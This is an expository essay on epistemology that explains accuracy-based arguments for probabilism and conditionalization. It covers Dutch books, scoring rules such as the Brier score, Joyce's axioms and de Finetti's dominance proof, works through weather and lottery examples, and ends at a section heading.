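# Accuracy arguments for rational credences, and whether a reasoner can meet them without preferences

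## What is a credal norm, and why look for a justification that needs no preferences?

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition. A woman who is 70 per cent sure that she locked the door has a credence of 0.7 that she did. A credal norm is a rule about which credences a rational reasoner may have. Two norms form the core of the Bayesian view of belief. Probabilism requires the credences that someone holds at any one time to satisfy the axioms of probability. Conditionalization is a rule for how those credences should change when evidence comes in. Probabilism is fairly uncontroversial by the standards of philosophy, but people disagree about why anyone should follow it. For most of the twentieth century, the usual justifications relied on bets and preferences. Accuracy arguments are newer and rely only on how far credences are from the truth.

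### A forecaster's credences

Suppose that Ana, a forecaster, is thinking this evening about two propositions: X, that it will rain tomorrow, and E, that the barometer will fall overnight. The set of propositions in which she has credences is her agenda. It contains X and E, together with everything she can build from them with "not", "and" and "or". A world is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition on the agenda. Ana's agenda allows four worlds, and she spreads her confidence over them like this:

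| Rain tomorrow (X) | Barometer falls (E) | Ana's credence |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.2 |
| false | false | 0.4 |

An assignment that made X and E both true and "X and E" false would not be a world, because logic rules it out.

Write C(A) for a reasoner's credence in A. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives it, probabilism then requires the following:

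- C(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, and C(A) = 0 if A is a contradiction.
- C(A or B) = C(A) + C(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

Ana's credences satisfy the probability axioms. Her credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and her credence in no rain is 0.6. These must sum to 1 because "rain or no rain" is a tautology and its two parts can't both be true. To satisfy the axioms, she also must not be more confident of heavy rain than of rain. But many different credences satisfy the axioms. A colleague with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain satisfies them too, and probabilism doesn't determine whether Ana or her colleague has judged the weather correctly.

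Conditionalization covers the next morning. If Ana learns E and nothing more, and her earlier credence in E was above zero, her new credence in X should be

C_new(X) = C(X and E) / C(E).

For Ana that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. She discards the two worlds in which the barometer held steady and keeps the ratios between her credences in the remaining worlds. A closely related norm requires her updating plan to follow the same formula. Her updating plan is the rule she fixes this evening for what to believe on each piece of evidence that might arrive.

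### The sure loss

The best-known argument for probabilism starts from betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence x in X, its expected payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, so £x looks like the most she should pay for it. By the same reasoning, she should be willing to sell it for £x or more.

Suppose a man has credence 0.6 in rain and credence 0.6 in no rain. He will pay £0.60 for a ticket on each, spending £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out £1, so he loses £0.20 whether or not it rains. Had his credences been 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker would have bought both tickets from him for £0.80 and collected £1. Bettors call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a proof that every violation of the axioms exposes a bettor of this kind to a Dutch book. It also sketches the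 converse, that someone with probabilistic credences who pays no more for a bet than its expected payoff never ends up with a set of bets that is certain to lose.

A theorem about bets needs further premises to support a conclusion about rationality. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* adds two philosophical ones. The first, Ramsey's Thesis, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, ties credences to the prices a reasoner ought to pay for bets. According to the second, credences are irrational if they require choices that are sure to leave her worse off than some other choices open to her.

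David Lewis extended the idea to conditionalization by spreading the bets over time, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) recounts. Suppose Ana plans to ignore the barometer. If it falls, she will keep her credence in rain at 0.4, although the formula gives 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her plan can proceed as follows.

1. This evening he sells her, for £0.60, a ticket that pays £1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and £0.60 if the barometer does not fall. Her credences make that a fair price: 0.3 × £1 + 0.5 × £0.60.
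2. He also sells her, for £0.10, a ticket that pays £0.20 if the barometer falls.
3. If the barometer does fall, he buys from her, for £0.40, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. That is what her plan will then make her accept.

If the barometer holds steady, Ana recovers £0.60 of the £0.70 she spent. If it falls, she receives £0.20 and £0.40, and the two rain tickets cancel out, so she again recovers £0.60. Either way, she loses £0.10. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a set of three bets with the same structure, the last made only after the evidence comes in, and his bettor loses two cents.

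This argument assumes that the bettor wants money and values each further pound as much as the last. Hardly anyone is like that, which is why few people would stake everything they own on a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. The bettor must also set prices from her credences in a particular way, and the philosopher Brian Hedden has questioned whether incoherent reasoners should do so. *On the Expected Utility Objection* illustrates his point with a man who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Ramsey's Thesis requires him to sell a £100 ticket on rain for £65, since he values it at £60. Yet if he weights each outcome of the sale by his credence in it, he gets 0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8, and he should refuse. The essay goes on to repair the argument, but the difficulty shows how much the argument depends on the link between belief and choice.

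### Credences read off from preferences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing. His main project, in a 1926 essay, was to derive a person's credences and utilities together from her preferences. A utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome.

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* outlines a method for working out an agent's credences from her preferences. It starts with a proposition that she thinks is as likely to be true as false and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. We can identify such a proposition from her preferences, because if she is offered a better prize if it is true and a worse one if it is false, she doesn't mind if the prizes are swapped. If she is indifferent between a middling prize for certain and a bet on this proposition that gives her either a good prize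 or a bad one, the middling prize is halfway between the other two in utility. Repeated comparisons of this kind produce a utility scale. Suppose that on Ana's scale a concert ticket is worth 10, a book 6 and nothing 0, and that the weather makes no difference to how much she enjoys any of them. If she is indifferent between getting the book for certain and getting the concert ticket only if tomorrow is dry, with nothing otherwise, her credence that tomorrow will be dry must be 0.6.

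The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a more general theorem of this type. Such theorems start from axioms on preference, for instance that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, breaks the resulting argument into three premises:

1. The preferences of an ideally rational agent satisfy the axioms.
2. Preferences that satisfy the axioms maximize expected utility relative to some probabilistic credences and some utilities, and the pair is more or less unique.
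3. The credences and utilities in that representation are the ones the agent really has.

It follows that an ideally rational agent has probabilistic credences. The second premise is the theorem. Christensen criticises the third, citing a result by Lyle Zynda. Zynda found that credences that violate the probability axioms can fit the same preferences as probabilistic ones, if they are combined with utilities by a non-standard rule. So we cannot infer from the preferences alone that the agent's credences are probabilistic. We need some other reason to favour the probabilistic representation, and if the only reason is convenience, a norm of belief rests on a mere convention about how to represent the agent.

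A Dutch book argument assumes less about an agent's preferences than a representation theorem does. It requires only that the agent care about one thing, money or some stand-in for it. A representation theorem requires a rich pattern of preferences across outcomes and gambles, so it doesn't apply to an agent who has none.

### Joyce's complaint

The philosopher James Joyce thought that both the money and the preferences were irrelevant. His *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) separates prudential reasons for a belief, which concern its effect on the believer's happiness, from epistemic reasons, which concern how accurately it represents the world. A Dutch book gives a prudential reason. Joyce quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who wrote in 1979 that a guaranteed loss "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs".

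*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an example in which a bookmaker takes money from people with incoherent credences, but an eccentric pays them handsomely. The eccentric would make incoherence profitable, but nobody would conclude that it had become a reasonable way to think about the weather. It is then hard to see why the bookmaker's existence should show that incoherence is unreasonable.

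Defenders of the Dutch book argument have a good reply, which is that the loss is a symptom of inconsistency. The man with credences 0.6 and 0.6 values the two tickets at £1.20 when he prices them separately, but together they guarantee £1, which he values at £1. He therefore values the same thing differently under two descriptions, even if he never places a bet. Joyce accepts this as the right reading of the argument but finds it insufficient, because the inconsistency lies in what the man values, and this doesn't explain what is wrong with his opinion about rain. Christensen is more hopeful, and treats the defective preferences as a sign of a purely epistemic defect. But this presupposes that there is an epistemic defect, and Joyce's question was what it consists in.

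Joyce's own proposal keeps much of the betting argument's structure but replaces monetary loss with inaccuracy. Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had described a game in which a miser announces a number for each proposition and then pays a fine that grows with the distance between her numbers and the truth. Joyce replaces the miser with an "accuracy miser", who cares about the distance itself. His task is harder in one respect, because he has to show that his penalties really measure inaccuracy. De Finetti and Savage could choose any system of fines, since a miser will want to keep any fine low.

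### The shape of an accuracy argument

Nearly all accuracy arguments follow one pattern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They start with a measure of inaccuracy, or with conditions that any legitimate measure must meet. They add a rule of choice from decision theory, such as never choosing an option when some alternative is better in every world. A theorem then shows that anyone who breaks the norm being defended also breaks the rule of choice, so the norm follows.

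A simple example uses plain beliefs, which a person either holds or doesn't hold. Each false belief scores 2, each true belief scores −1, and suspended judgment scores 0, with lower scores better. Ana believes both that it will rain all day tomorrow and that it will stay dry all day. If one of these is true, she scores 2 − 1 = 1. If it rains for only an hour, both are false and she scores 4. If she had suspended judgment on both, she would have scored 0 in either case. This shows, without using bets, that holding both beliefs violates the rule of choice.

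But the argument works only if we assume that error is worse than truth is good. If a true belief instead scores −2 and a false one 1, the pair scores −1 when one of the beliefs is true, which is better than suspending judgment. Arguments about credences need their own assumptions about how to measure inaccuracy.

### Three meanings of "without utilities"

People who say that accuracy arguments do without utilities may mean that the premises involve no practical utility, and so no bets, money, or views about which outcomes in the world are worth having. Joyce claims this, and his claim seems justified. The Dutch book argument and the representation theorems, by contrast, do rely on such practical considerations in their premises.

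The claim that the premises contain no value function of any kind would be much stronger. Ana's scores already make it doubtful, since the argument uses them to rank belief states as better or worse and then applies a rule of choice to the ranking. Many philosophers in the field speak openly of "epistemic utility", the purely epistemic value of a set of credences at a world, and usually take it to be accuracy.

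The phrase may instead mean that the reasoner has no preferences. Christensen thinks the idea that a being could represent the world in degrees, on the basis of evidence, "without having utilities or preferences at all" is perfectly coherent. Whether he is right depends on what credences are, which the premises of an argument for probabilism do not settle.

An argument can avoid utilities in one of these ways but rely on them in another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a repaired Dutch book argument that does not require the reasoner to care about money. It introduces an imaginary twin who has exactly the same beliefs and whose only goal is to grow richer, and it assumes that if the reasoner's beliefs are epistemically rational, so are the twin's. The premises rely on the twin's practical utility, but that assumption does not require the original reasoner to want anything. Joyce's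 premises don't involve money, but under his basic norm an epistemically rational agent "must strive" for accurate credences, and an agent who strives for accuracy seems to prefer having it to lacking it.

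## How is the accuracy of a credence measured?

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if the proposition is false. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, but it doesn't determine whether being slightly wrong about two propositions is worse than being badly wrong about one. Accuracy arguments need answers to questions like this, and they get them from scoring rules. A scoring rule is a pair of formulas for a credence's inaccuracy, one for when the proposition is true and one for when it is false, so lower scores are better.

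### Three scoring rules

Write x for someone's credence in a proposition. The table gives three common rules, with their scores for a credence of 0.8.

| Rule | Score if true | Score if false | 0.8 in a truth | 0.8 in a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 − x | x | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic | (1 − x)² | x² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) | 0.22 | 1.61 |

All three rules penalise a credence more the further it is from the truth, but the penalty grows at different rates. Raising a credence in a falsehood from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the penalty under the absolute-value rule, 0.17 under the quadratic rule and 0.69 under the logarithmic rule. Being certain of a falsehood carries a penalty of 1 under the first two rules and an infinite penalty under the third.

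The Brier score extends the quadratic rule to a whole set of credences by adding up the scores for every proposition on the agenda. The meteorologist Brier proposed it in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. Suppose the agenda contains only "rain" and "no rain", and Ana's credences in these are 0.4 and 0.6. Her Brier score is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if it rains and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if it stays dry. Her colleague, with credences 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), divides such totals by the number of propositions, which doesn't affect comparisons on the same agenda.

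### Strict propriety

This evening Ana can't tell which credence in rain will turn out to be the most accurate. But she can work out which one she should expect to be the most accurate, by weighting the two possible scores by her own credence. If her credence in X is p, the expected quadratic score of a credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to x is −2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x, which simplifies to 2(x − p). This is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the expected score has its only minimum at x = p. Ana therefore expects her own credence to be less inaccurate than any other. The expected score equals p(1 − p) + (x − p)², so she expects any other credence x to score (x − p)² worse than her own. Her credence is 0.4, so she expects it to score 0.24 and her colleague's credence of 0.9 to score 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49.

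A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every p, someone with credence p expects that credence to be less inaccurate than any other. For a set of propositions, this means that anyone whose credences satisfy the probability axioms expects them to be less inaccurate than any other credences in those propositions. The Brier score has this property because it sums the quadratic scores of the individual credences, the quadratic rule is strictly proper, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

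The definition applies only to people whose credences satisfy the probability axioms, since nobody else has a well-defined expected score. Joyce's 1998 paper describes a man with a credence of 1/3 in each of three propositions, exactly one of which is true, and a credence of 3/4 that one of the last two is true. The weight of the first possibility in his expectations depends on whether he treats the other two separately or together. An argument for probabilism therefore can't start from the premise that everyone should minimize expected inaccuracy.

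There are many strictly proper rules, and Joyce (2009) gives a method for constructing them, based on work by the statistician Mark Schervish. The method starts with any function m(x) that is positive between 0 and 1. As the credence x rises, the score for a truth falls at the rate (1 − x)m(x) and the score for a falsehood rises at the rate x·m(x). For someone with credence p, the expected score then has the derivative m(x)(x − p), so its minimum is again at x = p. Setting m(x) = 2 produces the quadratic rule, and setting m(x) = 1/(x(1 − x)) produces the logarithmic one. Some philosophers interpret m as describing the bets a person might face.

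The absolute-value rule is not strictly proper. Someone with a credence of p expects a credence of x to score p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, which equals p + (1 − 2p)x. If her credence is 0.8, she expects a score of 0.32 from that credence but only 0.2 from a credence of 1, so she expects to become more accurate by becoming certain. Of the rules that raise the distance from the truth to a power, only the one that squares it is strictly proper. If we cube the distance, someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a credence of 2/3 to be the most accurate, and if we use the power 1.5, she expects a credence of about 0.94 to be the most accurate.

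### A lottery with three tickets

Much depends on whether the chosen rule lets a person expect other credences to be more accurate than her own. A lottery with three tickets, exactly one of which will win, shows why. One woman has a credence of 1/3 in each ticket's winning. Another has a credence of 0 in each, which violates the axioms because she is certain that some ticket will win.

Whichever ticket wins, the absolute-value rule gives the first woman a score of 2/3 for that ticket and 1/3 for each of the other two, a total of 4/3. It gives the second woman 1 for the winning ticket and 0 for each of the others, a total of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses this example to show that incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones at every world under this rule. The Brier score reverses the order,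 since the first woman scores 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3 and the second scores 1.

Both rules satisfy the principle that credences are better when they are closer to the truth. That principle alone therefore doesn't support probabilism, and defenders of probabilism need a reason to reject the absolute-value rule. They can't reject it just because it favours incoherent credences, since the argument is supposed to settle whether incoherence is a defect.

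### Joyce's axioms and Maher's attack

Joyce's original argument didn't choose a particular rule. Instead it listed six conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must satisfy:

- Structure: inaccuracy is never negative, it changes continuously with the credences, and it grows without limit as a credence moves further and further from the truth.
- Extensionality: inaccuracy depends only on the credences and on which propositions are true.
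- Dominance: if two sets of credences differ over one proposition only, the set that is closer to the truth about that proposition is more accurate.
- Normality: only the distance between each credence and the truth matters, so equal distances make for equal inaccuracy, even at different worlds.
- Weak Convexity: if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate at a world, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
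- Symmetry: if two sets are equally inaccurate at a world, a compromise a quarter of the way from the first to the second is as inaccurate as a compromise a quarter of the way from the second to the first, and likewise for other fractions.

Joyce used these to prove that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate at every world.

The Dominance axiom rules out calibration, a measure that had attracted earlier philosophers. Someone is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the propositions in which she has a credence of 0.7 are true, and similarly for her other credences. Suppose two of four propositions are true. A woman with a credence of 1/2 in all four is perfectly calibrated. A man with credences of 1 in the two truths and of 0.1 and 0 in the two falsehoods is not, although each of his credences is closer to the truth than hers. Joyce concluded,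 it seems correctly, that calibration doesn't measure accuracy.

The last two axioms are much less secure. Joyce defended Weak Convexity by arguing that without it, someone could absurdly report that raising her confidence in X and Y had made her less accurate, and that raising it again by the same amounts had restored her original accuracy. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), correctly objected that this rationale justifies only a weaker condition. Suppose that X and Y are both false, and that someone moves from credences of 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2, and then to 0 and 1. On the absolute-value rule she scores 1 throughout, so the absurdity doesn't arise, but Weak Convexity still requires the midpoint to be better than the ends.

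Maher's attack on Symmetry is less convincing. Joyce argued that treating the two compromises differently would show an unmotivated bias. Maher replies with an example in which the absolute-value rule treats them differently for sensible reasons, but the example uses "credences" of −1 and 2. Joyce's formal framework allows such numbers, but nobody can be less than 0 per cent confident. If we keep credences between 0 and 1, the absolute-value score at any one world changes at a constant rate along the straight line between two sets of credences. All compromises between two equally inaccurate sets are therefore equally inaccurate, so the rule satisfies Symmetry.

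A different problem with Symmetry is that it excludes the logarithmic rule. For three true propositions, credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have the same logarithmic score as credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. But a compromise a quarter of the way from the first set to the second scores 1.53, while one a quarter of the way from the second to the first scores 1.51. Symmetry rules out this difference, and it is hard to see what is unreasonable about it.

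Maher also makes a positive case for the absolute-value rule. If a student gets 92, 98 and 97 out of 100 in three examinations, it is natural to say that she fell short of a perfect score by 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 points. Joyce (2009) replies that adding errors this way isn't natural everywhere, and gives archery as an example. Suppose that one arrow lands 9 inches below the bull's-eye and 2 inches to the right, and another lands 6 inches below and 6 inches to the right. The first is more accurate if we add the vertical and horizontal errors, by 11 inches to 12. But it is further away in a straight line, by about 9.2 inches to 8.5, and archers' round targets score by straight-line distance. This reply isn't decisive. Targets are round because no direction matters more than any other, whereas for an agenda each axis represents a separate proposition, which might be a reason to add up the errors one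 by one.

Joyce also tried to support convexity in a new way. An urn contains nine white balls and one black one. A woman has a credence of 0.1 that a man has drawn the black ball, and he has. A pill would raise or lower this credence by 0.01 at random. On the quadratic rule, the pill would raise her score from 0.81 to 0.8101 on average, making her slightly less accurate. On the absolute-value rule, it would make no difference on average. On the spherical rule, which gives a credence x in a truth the score 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²), it would make her slightly more accurate on average. Some people will think random tampering should never improve someone's beliefs on average. But the spherical rule is strictly proper, so the woman, who doesn't know which ball he drew, would expect the pill to make her less accurate. Joyce decided to treat convexity as optional. He also conceded that some of his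 1998 axioms lacked a good justification, and that the objections to Symmetry had merit.

### Rational credences that a measure must not condemn

Joyce's 2009 paper therefore argues from the credences that rational people can have. It uses objective chances, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die lands on 4, and David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which anyone who knows the chance of a proposition, and has no other relevant information, should adopt that chance as her credence.

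1. Any probability function could give the objective chances of the propositions on an agenda, and someone could learn that it does, and nothing more.
2. She should then adopt that function as her credences.
3. So every probability function is the uniquely rational response to some possible evidence.
4. If one set of credences is rational, and another is at least as good at every world and better at some, then the other set is rational too.
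5. So no legitimate measure can make any set of credences at least as good as a coherent set at every world and better at some.

Joyce later corrected the fifth step to exclude sets that only tie with a coherent set at every world. The argument gives a reason to reject the absolute-value rule. If the lottery is fair, credences of 1/3 are the right response, but on that rule credences of 0 are more accurate whichever ticket wins. The argument requires only that coherent credences be permissible in some situation, which even people who doubt probabilism should accept. It doesn't assume that every rational person has coherent credences.

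To reach strict propriety, Joyce adds an argument adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose a woman with coherent credences expects some other set to be at least as accurate as hers. Then by her own estimate she has no epistemic reason to keep her credences, and if she expects the other set to be more accurate, she has a reason to give hers up. Joyce compares her with someone who believes "X, but I don't believe X". If her credences are nevertheless the only rational response to her evidence, the measure of accuracy must be wrong. This step is more controversial than the previous ones. Maher, for instance, doesn't accept that rational people must expect their own credences to be the best.

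Alan Hájek has objected to the claim that any probability function could give the chances. People have credences about mathematics, ethics and the chances themselves, and it isn't clear that such propositions have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Richard Pettigrew has defended Joyce on this point. Joyce's paper also suggests an answer. If Extensionality holds, the score of a credence of 0.7 doesn't depend on what the proposition is about, so it is enough that someone could learn the chances for some agenda with the same logical structure. A measure that scores credences about coin tosses properly will then score credences about ethics the same way. I think this answer succeeds if we grant Extensionality, but it makes the argument depend on another of the 1998 axioms.

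A further worry in the encyclopedia is that someone could run the same argument with a different second step. Suppose that a mischievous god tells someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to her evidence. If she should then adopt it, no legitimate measure may rule out that set either. A defender of Joyce would answer that she shouldn't trust the god about incoherent credences, but can't say so before establishing probabilism. The original version avoids this problem because it appeals to chances, which satisfy the probability axioms. So the premises draw on the probabilistic structure of chance, although they don't say that credences must be coherent.

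### Distance from the ideal credences

Other philosophers have tried to derive a measure by treating inaccuracy as the distance between a reasoner's credences and the ideal ones, which at each world are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. In 2010 Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew gave conditions that only the Brier score satisfies. One of them requires inaccuracy to increase with the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) from the ideal credences.

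But they give no reason to use Euclidean distance. One could instead add up the differences themselves, as a taxi driver in Manhattan adds up blocks. According to the encyclopedia, if we measure distance this way and keep their other conditions, those conditions single out the absolute-value score instead of the Brier score. In the lottery, this changes which woman is more accurate. The argument therefore excludes the absolute-value score only through its choice of distance.

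Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia, also in 2010, derived the Brier score from conditions on how inaccuracy depends on the differences between credences and truth values, and on how people order propositions by confidence. One can ask why inaccuracy should depend on differences rather than ratios. If we use ratios, one of the permitted measures adds up −ln x over the true propositions, where x is the credence in each, and ignores the false ones. On this measure, someone who is certain of everything, including contradictions, gets a perfect score at every world. That is a good reason to reject the measure, but it comes from judging the measure's results, not from the idea of distance alone.

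*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) summarises a later book in which Pettigrew states the underlying view, which he calls perfectionism. On this view, the value of a thing is its closeness to the perfect thing of that kind, as one might judge a society by its closeness to utopia. Perfectionism explains why distance from the ideal credences should matter but not how to measure it, so Pettigrew adds axioms for closeness that only squared Euclidean distance satisfies.

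Pettigrew and Robert Williams have since improved on those axioms. Their version allows every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up scores over the agenda. Besides continuity and additivity, it uses a condition inspired by Frank Ramsey's remark about yellow toadstools. Ramsey thought that if someone always has the same degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew generalize this. If someone has the same credence in every proposition on an agenda, that credence is most accurate when it equals the proportion of those propositions that are true.

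For example, suppose two of three propositions are true and someone has credence x in all three. Her Brier score is 2(1 − x)² + x², which is lowest at x = 2/3, as the condition requires. Her absolute-value score is 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x, which is lowest at x = 1. The calculation resembles the one for strict propriety, with the proportion of truths in place of the probability p.

This condition escapes Joyce's criticism of calibration because it compares only people who each have the same credence in every proposition, and it is attractive in its own right. But it settles the lottery case without the other premises. On an agenda consisting of the three tickets, exactly one proposition is true at every world, so the condition makes credences of 1/3 more accurate than credences of 0. Someone who finds the absolute-value rule natural will probably reject the condition for this reason, and say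 that if most of the propositions are false and you must treat them all alike, you should reject them all. I find Ramsey's answer more plausible, but his opponent isn't making a logical mistake.

### Veritism and near misses

Pettigrew combines perfectionism with credal veritism, the view that the purely epistemic value of credences is their accuracy. Any other epistemic virtue of credences must then derive from their accuracy. His main rivals are evidentialists, who say that a credence should match how strongly the evidence supports the proposition. Pettigrew tries to show that accuracy explains the norms evidentialists care about, starting with probabilism.

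An argument from veritism to probabilism can be cited in defence of veritism without circularity. The defence relies only on the claim that if veritism is true, probabilism follows, and even opponents of veritism can accept that. Christopher Meacham raises a better objection than circularity. The arguments for different norms use different rules of choice, and he doubts that these rules are compatible or that they all rest on a concern for truth alone. Joyce is more cautious than Pettigrew and allows that things other than accuracy may have epistemic value. Maher is more sceptical, and thinks our concern with truth may be a concern to accept true propositions rather than to have credences close to the truth.

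Even a veritist may object that the usual measures ignore how similar a false possibility is to the true one. Suppose that tomorrow will be dry, and that two forecasters distinguish dry weather, light rain and heavy rain. Ana has credences of 0.5 in dry weather and 0.5 in light rain. Her colleague has 0.5 in dry weather and 0.5 in heavy rain. Each has a Brier score of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 over the three possibilities, but Ana's error seems smaller, because light rain is more like dry weather than heavy rain is. Philosophers call this kind of closeness to the truth verisimilitude. Oddie (2016), in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues that no proper measure of accuracy can adequately account for it.

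Joyce had considered a similar complaint in 1998. Copernicus thought the Earth's orbit was circular and Kepler thought it was elliptical. Both were wrong, strictly speaking, but Kepler was closer. Joyce answered that Kepler's error led him to many more true beliefs about other things, such as that the Earth's average distance from the Sun varies with the seasons. So his beliefs as a whole were more accurate, even if the score for each proposition ignores how close a false proposition is to the truth.

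This answer doesn't always work. Suppose we add to the weather agenda every proposition we can build from the three possibilities with "not", "and" and "or". Ana does better than her colleague on "dry or light rain", in which she has a credence of 1 and he has 0.5. But he does better by the same amount on "dry or heavy rain", and both now have a total Brier score of 1. To favour Ana, we have to give some propositions more weight than others. If we count "dry or light rain" twice, her total stays at 1 and his rises to 1.25. The measure remains strictly proper, because multiplying a proposition's score by a positive constant doesn't change which credence has the lowest expected score.

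Dunn's *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019) defends weighted scoring rules against Oddie. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2019), Schoenfield also argues that a proper measure can value verisimilitude, and constructs examples for certain ways of measuring the distance between worlds. She leaves open whether this is possible for every set of worlds, and most of her measures are not strictly proper. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* (2023), McCutcheon proves that for any finite set of worlds and any measure of distance between them, there is a strictly proper measure that values verisimilitude in a similar sense. Oddie's impossibility proof relies on a principle he calls Proximity, so he could reply that these measures don't value verisimilitude in the sense he intended. But they still show that strict propriety is compatible with giving credit for near misses.

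Giving credit for near misses in this way creates a problem for Joyce. If "dry or light rain" counts for more than "dry or heavy rain", inaccuracy no longer depends only on credences and truth values. This violates Extensionality, which his answer to Hájek relied on. We also need a way to decide which errors are near misses and how much credit they deserve. A forecaster who cares about crops may think light rain is more like heavy rain than like dry weather, and the truth values of the propositions don't show that she is wrong.

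## Why do incoherent credences do worse whatever turns out to be true?

The man who lost £0.20 to a bookmaker had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. His Brier score doesn't depend on the bets. If it rains, his credences miss the truth by 0.4 and 0.6, so he scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the errors swap and he scores 0.52 again. A woman with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Her credences are less inaccurate than his at every world, so philosophers say that they accuracy dominate his, or "dominate" them for short.

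The same method works in examples that aren't symmetric. Joyce uses credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X, which score 0.20 if X is true and 1.00 if X is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.18 and 0.98. The original credences add up to 0.8, and adding half of the missing 0.2 to each one produces the improvement. Larger agendas have no method this simple, but for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set dominates it.

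### The proof for the Brier score

De Finetti's proof is geometric. The credences for an agenda of two propositions give a point in a square, and those for an agenda of n propositions give a point c in an n-dimensional cube. Each world is a corner of the cube, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. For rain and no rain, only the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worlds.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the Brier score of c at a world v is the squared distance between c and v, written |v − c|². So one set of credences is more accurate than another at a world exactly when it is closer to that world's corner. The rest of the proof has three steps.

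1. **Coherent credences are the weighted averages of the worlds.** If someone's credences are coherent, a probability function gives each world a weight, and her credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Averaging the 1s and 0s with those weights produces the same number. Conversely, any weights that are never negative and add up to 1 define a probability function, and the weighted average gives each proposition its probability. Ana's credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, for example, are 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1). Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull of the worlds. For rain and no rain it is the line segment between the two corners.

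2. **An incoherent point has a nearest coherent point.** Suppose c lies outside the hull. The hull has no holes or dents and includes its own edges, so exactly one point p in it is closest to c. Now pick any world v and walk from p towards v. The whole path lies inside the hull, so no point on it can be closer to c than p is. After a fraction t of the walk, the squared distance from c is

   |p − c|² + 2t(p − c)·(v − p) + t²|v − p|²,

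   where the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". If the middle term were negative, a short enough walk would bring us closer to c than p, which is impossible. So (p − c)·(v − p) is at least 0.

3. **The nearest point is closer to every world.** At the end of the walk t = 1, and the formula gives the squared distance from c to v itself. Since the middle term is at least 0,

   |v − c|² ≥ |v − p|² + |p − c|².

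The last term is positive because c is not in the hull. So p is less inaccurate than c at v, and v could have been any world.

The proof also shows how much accuracy the incoherent reasoner loses. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider someone with a credence of 0.95 in one event and only 0.55 in a second event that must happen if the first does. The events could be heavy rain and rain, in that order. The possible worlds are then the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their hull is the triangle of all pairs in which the credence in rain is at least as high as the credence in heavy rain. The point in the triangle nearest to (0.95, 0.55) is (0.75, 0.75).

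| Credences | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 in heavy rain, 0.55 in rain | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.75 in each | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The squared distance between the two sets of credences is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is also the smallest improvement in the table. In light rain the improvement is 0.48. The guaranteed improvement grows with the distance to the hull, so it can also measure how incoherent someone is. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) develops this idea.

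### The same inequality makes a Dutch book

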